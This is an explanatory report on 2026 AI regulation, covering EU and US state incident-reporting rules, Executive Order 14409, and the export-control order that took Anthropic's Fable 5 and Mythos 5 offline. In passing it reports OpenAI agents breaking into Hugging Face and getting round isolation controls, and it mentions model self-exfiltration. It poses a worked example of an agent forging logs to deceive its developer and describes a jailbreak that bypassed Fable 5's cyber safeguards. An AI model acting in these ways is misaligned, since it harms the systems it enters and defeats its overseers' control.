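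SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if that standard is at least as strict. A developer that opts in complies with California law by meeting the federal standard and violates California law if it does not. Because the standard can be a guidance document, voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable in California against companies that opted in. New York has a similar rule but also requires a copy of each federal report. In Illinois, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a federal standard must also match the state's requirements on risk assessment and audits.

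California is meanwhile preparing to extend its law. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to study new safety rules, including a "kill switch", though his order did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. They would widen incident reporting, require developers to prepare verified shutdown procedures, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

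None of this was law at the start of December. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that Newsom planned an order the following week to help agencies prepare. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, had promised "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". If the legislature agrees, California will gain the power to withdraw a model, which its current law does not provide.

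### Reporting under the EU AI Act

Article 55 does not say how many days "without undue delay" allows. The code of practice does, counting from when the company learns that its model was involved. A signatory has

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

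The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Signing the code is optional, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A provider that has not signed must still obey Article 55, but the Commission would have to show that its delay was "undue" without a fixed deadline to rely on.

The delays to the AI Act do not affect these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, as part of a package called the digital omnibus. It left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

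Reports to the AI Office are confidential, but the act allows the EU to share information with foreign regulators under suitable confidentiality arrangements. LawAI notes that American officials could therefore learn about an incident from the EU even if no US law required the developer to report it.

### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may ask for measures against a systemic risk only if its evaluation of the model has found a serious and substantiated concern. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition. But the EU's principle of proportionality, which forbids measures harsher than their purpose requires, would make it hard for the Commission to justify a recall on weaker evidence.

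The act takes the terms "withdraw" and "recall" from product safety law and defines them only for AI systems. Withdrawal means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from those who already have it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. Switching off a hosted model achieves both, but published weights cannot be fully recalled.

The Commission gained this power, along with the ability to enforce it through fines, on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties in Article 55 began to apply. The process is less abrupt than an is-informed letter from BIS. Before fining a provider, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and let the company respond, and the company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts. A provider willing to risk the fine could therefore keep its model online in the meantime.

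The EU is also the only one of these governments where the same institution receives incident reports and can order a withdrawal. No US federal law requires developers to send incident reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so BIS depends on what companies volunteer and what other agencies pass on.

### A definition written for AI systems

LawAI's main criticism of the EU rules is that they use a definition of "serious incident" written for AI systems, not models. The AI Act distinguishes between a model, which is essentially a set of weights, and an AI system, which is a product built around a model for particular uses. Lawmakers wrote the act for systems and added the chapter on models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, without writing a new definition of "serious incident" for that chapter.

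The existing definition lists all the harms for which the code sets deadlines, such as death and serious harm to property, except cybersecurity breaches. It suits a medical device or a system that runs a power grid, but fits poorly when a model breaks into an ordinary company's computers and copies files, because "property" here seems to mean physical objects. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, though on a literal reading of the definition it may have had no duty to do so.

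The Commission has tried to close the gap through its guidelines. Paragraph 103 extends serious incidents to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyberattacks and the copying out of a model's weights. The code of practice uses similar wording. Someone could still read "related to the model" as covering only attacks on the model. LawAI argues that the Commission must have had models in mind as attackers too, because the guidelines mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies out its own weights. The code also lists cyber offences among the risks that signatories must manage.

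LawAI's argument from the law's purpose is persuasive. Article 55 exists to inform regulators about the dangers of the most capable models, and it would do this badly if it left out most cyberattacks by those models. The argument is weaker when the Commission seeks to impose a fine, because guidelines cannot add a duty to a statute and EU courts expect penalties to have a clear legal basis. A company that had not signed the code and did not report a break-in would have a reasonable defence.

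The guidelines also do not say how bad a breach must be to count as "serious". In the Hugging Face case, LawAI points to signs of seriousness such as the number of agents involved and the fact that they got round controls meant to isolate them. It is also unclear how far the act covers models that a company uses only internally, since the act mainly applies to models on the EU market. LawAI thinks a report should include an internal model if a released one was also involved, because the act covers indirect causes. An incident that involved only internal models could go unreported.

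LawAI wants the AI Office to settle these points in new guidelines and to reward companies that report openly. The code already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests the office could go further by treating companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and by monitoring them rather than punishing them.

### A worked example

Suppose a large developer learns at 09:00 on Monday 11 January 2027 that its AI agent has broken into another company's server and copied some files. Nobody is hurt, all three laws cover the model, and the developer has signed the EU code.

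On these facts, neither California nor New York requires a report, because no one was killed or injured, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the developer's own weights are safe. The EU's code probably does require one if the event counts as serious, because the model carried out a cyberattack.

The answer in the two states changes if the agent also forged its activity logs to hide the break-in from its developer. The incident could then fall within the deception category, provided the forgery happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the developer concludes that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If the developer knows all this at 09:00 on the Monday, the deadlines, including those for the more serious variants, are as follows.

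| Deadline | Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 12 January, 09:00 | California and New York, 24 hours | The incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, for example because the server controls hospital equipment |
| Wednesday 13 January | EU code, 2 days | The attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |
| Thursday 14 January, 09:00 | New York, 72 hours | The agent deceived its developer as described |
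| Saturday 16 January | EU code, 5 days | The break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Tuesday 26 January | California, 15 days | The agent deceived its developer as described |

The state deadlines move if the developer learns about the forged logs later. If its engineers find them at 15:00 on Wednesday 13 January, New York's 72 hours end at 15:00 on Saturday 16 January and California's 15 days end on Thursday 28 January. The EU deadlines stay the same, because they depend on the break-in rather than the forged logs.

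The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If the agent had broken into the hospital's server without deceiving its developer, and no patient had yet been harmed, the rule would not apply under either state's wording, despite the danger to patients. Any sensible developer would still warn the hospital and the police.

In the EU, if the developer filed its first report on 16 January and the incident was still unresolved, it would have to send an update by 13 February. If it resolved the incident on 22 January, the final report would be due by 23 March. If the files contained personal data covered by the GDPR, the company whose server the agent entered would also normally have to notify its privacy regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach. In Illinois, the developer would need to determine whether the reporting duty begins in 2027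 or 2028.

### A jailbreak that causes no harm

If a researcher shows a developer a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause damage, it is not a critical safety incident in California or New York. Nobody has been hurt, and the researcher has not accessed the weights. The deception category does not apply either, because it covers a model that deceives its developer, whereas in a jailbreak a user manipulates the model.

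The EU's definition also requires harm. The Commission's examples of a "serious cybersecurity breach" involve stolen weights and attacks on computer systems. A jailbreak prompt that produces a forbidden answer in a researcher's test involves neither, though the developer could ask whether it counts, since it defeats a protective measure. LawAI thinks near misses should be reportable when they reveal a material increase in systemic risk, and it asks the Commission to clarify whether they already are.

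A serious jailbreak can still create reporting duties indirectly. Signatories to the EU code give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and they must update it if they have reason to believe the explanation no longer holds. A universal jailbreak could require an update if the explanation depended on the model's safeguards, though a narrow one probably would not.

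In California, and from January 2027 in New York, a developer's published framework may matter more than the definition of an incident. A large developer can be penalized for breaking a promise in its framework to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. The same promise in a blog post would not have that effect, although the rule against misleading statements would still apply. A developer that knew of a universal jailbreak and kept telling the public that its safeguards reliably prevented catastrophic misuse could violate that rule, even if it had no duty to report the jailbreak.

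No comparable federal duty existed in June 2026, when the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The voluntary executive order signed that month did not create one.

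## April to early June 2026: early access for the US government and a voluntary order

No federal law required AI developers to report to the US government in spring 2026, so it learned about the most capable models mainly from what developers chose to show it. Anthropic briefed officials on Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of the Mythos 5 model that the company later had to switch off. Several agencies used or tested Mythos Preview while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in two courts. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was meant to create a regular, voluntary channel for developers to give the government this kind of early access.

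### Mythos Preview and its partners

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure that it would not damage the company's own systems. The model was unusually good at finding "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's developers, and at working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reports thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times.

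This ability can help attackers break into software as well as help defenders repair it. Anthropic therefore did not release the model to the public and offered it for defensive work to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Anthropic made this decision and chose the partners itself. No law required it to hold the model back. According to the system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk (its Responsible Scaling Policy) did not require it either.

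On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of close work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It does not say whether officials proposed or rejected any organisations. Anthropic set the security requirements that new members had to meet. The company also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release such abilities generally. By 12 June it had released Fable 5 to the public.

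### What officials saw and tested

Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's full capabilities before any outside organisation received it, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Later in April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", PC Gamer reported, citing BBC News.

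Access varied between agencies. On 21 April the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have access, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA, which helps protect civilian government networks, banks and power plants. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies. CISA eventually got the model, though a US official told Defense One (2026) that Cairncross's office had still not set clear parameters for using it.

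Less is publicly known about what government testers did before the April release. The system card says that outside groups, "including government organizations", tested the model for risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic used the results in its risk assessment but did not name the organizations. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, is a likely candidate, since its 2024 agreement with Anthropic covered access before release. Axios wrote on 21 April that CAISI had "reportedly" been testing Mythos, but did not say when the testing started. CAISI does not appear to have published any results, so outsiders cannot tell what it found or whether its findings affected the release.

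The British evidence is better. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says that the UK's AI Security Institute had early access, although the institute does not say in its own account whether it ran its tests before 7 April. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

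The second kind simulated an attack on a whole company network. The attack had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment. Neither network had active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

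These results were soon out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of the model completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three. A test done before release therefore describes only the version that the developer handed over. The developer can also decline to hand one over. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before releasing it that September.

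### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic in autumn 2025 that it wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts these talks. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth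 announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it did not receive one formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted that officials were meanwhile discussing working with Anthropic on Mythos, which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it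 two to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so.

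### The text of Executive Order 14409

That spring the White House considered an order requiring developers to get government approval before deploying a model. It planned a signing for 21 May, then called it off. During drafting, the period of early government access fell from 90 days to 30. The order Trump signed on 2 June does not require approval.

Section 3, on new models, gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified set of tests that measure a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't set the threshold and leaves that to the director of the NSA. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

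The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, because the criteria are secret. Agencies can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The firm also finds it notable that the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent organisation, which has only a consulting role. The choice of the NSA was especially awkward for Anthropic, which was suing the department the agency belongs to.

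The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer ask whether a model was covered, give the government early access to it, and choose the first outside users together with officials. They finished it in August. The order allowed the government up to 30 days of access before a covered model went to the developer's first partners. If a developer planned to send the model to those partners on 1 October, it could give the government access from 1 September at the earliest, or offer only a week.

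The period also ends when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", not when it releases the model to the public. The White House's text doesn't specify how long access should stay limited to those partners or what must happen before the public release. A developer could release the model to the public a day after its partners received it, or keep it restricted for a year.

The clearest change from Anthropic's practice in April was that officials would help the developer choose which partner companies received the strongest models first. Early access can be a commercial advantage as well as a security measure. The order does not specify who decides if the two sides disagree. The developer presumably has the last word, since it can leave the framework, but using that power would mean a quarrel with the government.

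Access is subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against leaks by insiders, but the order left the details for later. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, notes that participating developers might face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. It adds that collecting such information in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

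### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also required the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days to deal with the software flaws that these models find. The Treasury would set it up with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, and AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse would coordinate searches for flaws so that participants did not interfere with each other, confirm that reported flaws were real, and decide which repairs to distribute first.

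The order addressed a practical need. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, and the company said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing them. Known but unfixed flaws are also valuable to attackers. But the order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Ropes & Gray warns companies that a court might later be able to demand the information they share.

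The order also directed CISA to help smaller organisations, such as rural hospitals and community banks, obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". So the administration wanted more defenders to use these models while it sought early access to them for itself.

### A disclaimer with limits

Under section 3(c) of the order, the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, "preclearance" or permits for the development, publication, release or distribution of new models. An agency could not, for example, cite the framework as legal authority for making developers wait 30 days.

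However, the clause does not forbid a licence requirement under the other laws that section 5 leaves intact. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer facing such a requirement could quote section 3(c) as evidence of the president's policy but could not sue to enforce it.

### A usable channel or an offer companies could not refuse

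In June, lawyers could read the order in two quite different ways. One was that it created a workable voluntary channel. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, calls the American approach "comparatively light-touch" beside the EU's binding rules. It describes the order as a continuation of the voluntary testing promises that the Biden White House obtained from developers in 2023, now directed at cybersecurity, and points out that the order includes no penalty for developers that stay out. Anthropic had briefed officials on Mythos that spring before any such framework existed, which also suggests that a voluntary channel could work.

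The other view is that refusing would do a large developer too much harm. Ropes & Gray expects that if most companies join a voluntary scheme, it will tend to become the standard by which others judge every company, and those outside it may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. Levi and colleagues describe the order as light-touch, but they also warn that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts, obtain federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners.

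The circumstances support the second view, despite the wording of the order. The Pentagon dispute had shown what could happen to a company that rejected the government's terms, even in a contract negotiation it was legally free to leave. It concerned military use of Claude, not early access to new models, and does not prove that officials would have punished a developer for ignoring the framework. But a company deciding whether to take part had good reason to consider more than the penalties written in the order.

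Some commentators had the opposite worry, that a voluntary scheme was too weak for the danger. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. Executive Order 14409 gave no official the power to stop a developer from releasing a model, even if the NSA had judged it exceptionally dangerous.

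## 12 June 2026: the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Executive Order 14409 gave officials no power to stop a release, so ten days after President Trump signed it, his administration used export controls. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. By about 10 pm, Anthropic had cut off all its customers' access to both models.

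The two sides broadly agree on these facts but disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. People close to Anthropic describe a phone call that gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, while officials describe hours of pleading. Most of this evidence comes from people who spoke anonymously and had a stake in the dispute.

### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking infrastructure and questions about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to study and respond to jailbreaks. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners that already had Mythos Preview, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).

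Officials knew the launch was coming. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says that the company notified the government several times and that the government did not object. A later Axios newsletter reports that Anthropic had received explicit approval to deploy. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports that people close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it days before the launch.

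It is unclear what "approval" meant, since no law required any. It may mean only that the testers raised no objection. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration officials said Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order, but the order was voluntary and its framework was unfinished, so there was little for the company to breach.

Anthropic and the administration had already clashed over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to the Washington Post. Other outlets suggested that this was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking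 it with China.

According to the White House, officials first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this dispute, a couple of weeks before the June letter. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company revoked the firm's access without any such threat. The Washington Post also reported that the NSA was pressing the administration for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, some officials wanted controls before anyone had reported a jailbreak. But according to Anthropic, no official told it to hold back the launch.

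### How Amazon's report reached officials

In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 give the kind of help with software vulnerabilities that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to Herrera and Nolan, and to the Financial Times.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter with the government. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned the flaw to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a previously scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

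Other reports differ on the details. Axios says Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its researchers' report, while the Financial Times says Jassy discussed the issue with officials on Friday. These could be separate conversations.

It is also unclear whether Amazon came forward unprompted. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Politico, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the company was responding to a government request for feedback. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether the White House had asked for the tests. Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

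At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which does not name them. Officials therefore probably had information besides Amazon's report, but only that report's contents have become public in any detail.

A White House official told Politico that officials ran Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". Another official said the government ran its own tests, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reported. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, so any government test of this jailbreak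 must have been quick.

Semafor reported a further suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. According to Nolan, Semafor said it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

### Amazon's roles

When Amazon's researchers found the flaw, Amazon was Anthropic's investor, supplier and customer. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, and Anthropic had promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). Amazon was also one of the first companies to use Mythos Preview for defensive security work.

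Amazon's motive is unknown. Serious damage to Anthropic could reduce the value of Amazon's investment and its cloud revenue, so sabotage is a less plausible explanation. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether Jassy expected his comments to lead to export controls, although he would almost certainly have known of the tension between Anthropic and the administration. It is also reasonable for a large cloud company to report a flaw to the developer and then to the government.

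### The calls on Friday afternoon

On Friday morning Bessent, who joined remotely, met with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and other officials to discuss the model. After the meeting, officials tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They told Politico they had heard he was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first asked for Amodei around noon, that he was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes, and that Anthropic had offered other senior leaders in the meantime.

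Amodei then took part in three calls with about six senior officials in total, including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was specific and less dangerous than a jailbreak that would remove all of Fable 5's safeguards. He asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model. According to a senior White House official, Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

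The accounts differ on what officials asked for and how Anthropic responded.

| Question | Administration's account | Account from Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| When did the talks start? | Officials spoke with the company for hours early on Friday (Axios) | The government called at 1 pm (Axios) |
| What did officials ask for? | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model (David Sacks, in Nolan) | Take both models down within 90 minutes (Axios) |
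| What did they say about the threat? | They had "proof" after consulting the NSA (Politico) | They called it a "national security threat" and gave no further details (Axios) |
| How did Anthropic respond? | It refused, and dismissed the problem as isolated (Nolan; Politico) | It asked at once what the threat was so that it could fix it (Axios) |
| Why did the letter follow? | It was a "last resort" after hours of begging (Politico) | There was no begging, only a deadline (Politico) |

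Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still advised the administration, gave his version on X the next day. The other accounts in the table come from unnamed people.

The two versions are partly compatible. A 90-minute deadline starting at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived, so officials could have set the deadline and then spent the afternoon urging Anthropic to comply. The claim that talks with the company began early on Friday is harder to reconcile with Politico's chronology, in which officials tried to reach Amodei only after their morning meeting. Politico's "24-hour effort" to persuade Anthropic must also include time officials spent talking among themselves or with Amazon.

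According to the more detailed accounts, the 90-minute deadline was given in a phone call that had no legal force of its own. The licence requirement came later, with the letter, and Anthropic ended access about four and a half hours after that. Some reports instead describe the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order. Axios, Politico, Nolan and the Financial Times all attribute the 90-minute figure to someone close to Anthropic, possibly the same person, so it is less well supported than the number of reports suggests.

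Even on Sacks's account, Anthropic had little choice that afternoon. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing this kind of problem would take weeks of research and that new jailbreaks might still appear, so a demand to fix the flaw immediately or withdraw the model was close to a demand to withdraw it. Anthropic could have offered to pause access while it investigated, and one person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that this would have prevented the order. Anthropic's side denies that the company refused to resolve the issue, but the company does not offer a pause in any of these accounts.

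President Trump seems to have been involved in the decision. A US official told Axios that Lutnick called Amodei at Trump's direction, told him the company had to resolve the issue quickly, and warned that a letter imposing export controls was coming.

### What the letter required

Anthropic says it received the letter at 5:21 pm, while other reports put the time at just after 5 pm or about 5:30. Axios says the White House sent it, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department did, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Amodei. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

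Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists what the requirement covered:

- sending a model out of the United States;
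- sending it from one foreign country to another;
- transferring it within a foreign country;
- releasing it to a "foreign person" inside the United States, including an Anthropic employee.

A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful US resident, or an organisation not incorporated in the US, according to Harvard Law Review. Anthropic's statement that the order covered "any foreign national" was therefore slightly too broad, since some foreign nationals are lawful residents. To apply the rule accurately, the company would have needed to know a user's immigration status as well as their nationality.

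The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or cancelling it. Anthropic could apply for a licence through the agency's online portal. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn.

### The missing explanation

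Reuters and Bloomberg both saw copies of the letter but describe its reasoning differently. Reuters says Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg says he gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Both can be right, because Lutnick named the type of risk that the laws he cited require without giving the facts behind it. Harvard Law Review notes that he did not say which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

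This supports Anthropic's complaint that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company said on the night of 12 June that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow jailbreak. But it had seen a demonstration of the technique and had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

Anthropic said the demonstration found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. It named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one model with the same level of ability. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions software defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

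Officials replied that the bypass gave access to dangerous cyber abilities. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Anthropic was judging what the researchers had found, while officials seem to have been more worried about what else someone might get from the same model. The demonstration alone could not show how far the technique would go, and testers examined this during the talks that followed.

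Officials also objected that Anthropic had released Fable 5 knowing that a jailbreak was possible. The company had acknowledged this at launch, saying it aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch misuse through monitoring. If the government would not accept any jailbreak, it could have objected before the launch.

### Why everyone lost access

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic could in theory have kept serving Americans in the United States, but four features of the order and of Anthropic's service made this impractical that night.

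First, blocking users by location would not have been enough. Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad, as OpenAI blocked users in Italy in 2023, but the letter also covered foreign persons inside the United States, who connect from the same places as Americans.

Second, Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality, as AFP reported in The Star's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*. The problem is worse when a business connects its own software to Claude, because Anthropic may know which company is paying but not which employee or customer typed a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls to check users' nationality.

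Third, the order took effect immediately. Even if Anthropic had decided to ask users for proof of status, it could not have checked so many people's documents in one evening. Answering any request in the meantime might have broken the law.

Fourth, the ban applied to Anthropic's own staff. Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born workers needed access to the models. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the order could affect employees in allied countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom. This alone did not require Anthropic to cut off American customers, but it would probably have made the models harder to run and repair, because some of the people who normally did that work could no longer use them.

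The government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless it had a licence, and the company chose to disable both models for all customers. A partial service might have been easier for Mythos 5, which had far fewer users, all of them vetted organisations. But those organisations could employ foreign nationals, and Anthropic would have had to rely on each one to stop those employees from using the model. The company left its other Claude models running because the order did not cover them.

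The government may have wanted a total shutdown from the start. The US official who spoke to Axios said that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is accurate, the shutdown was not simply Anthropic's overreaction to a narrower order. Officials probably used a ban on foreign access because export controls were the fastest power they had.

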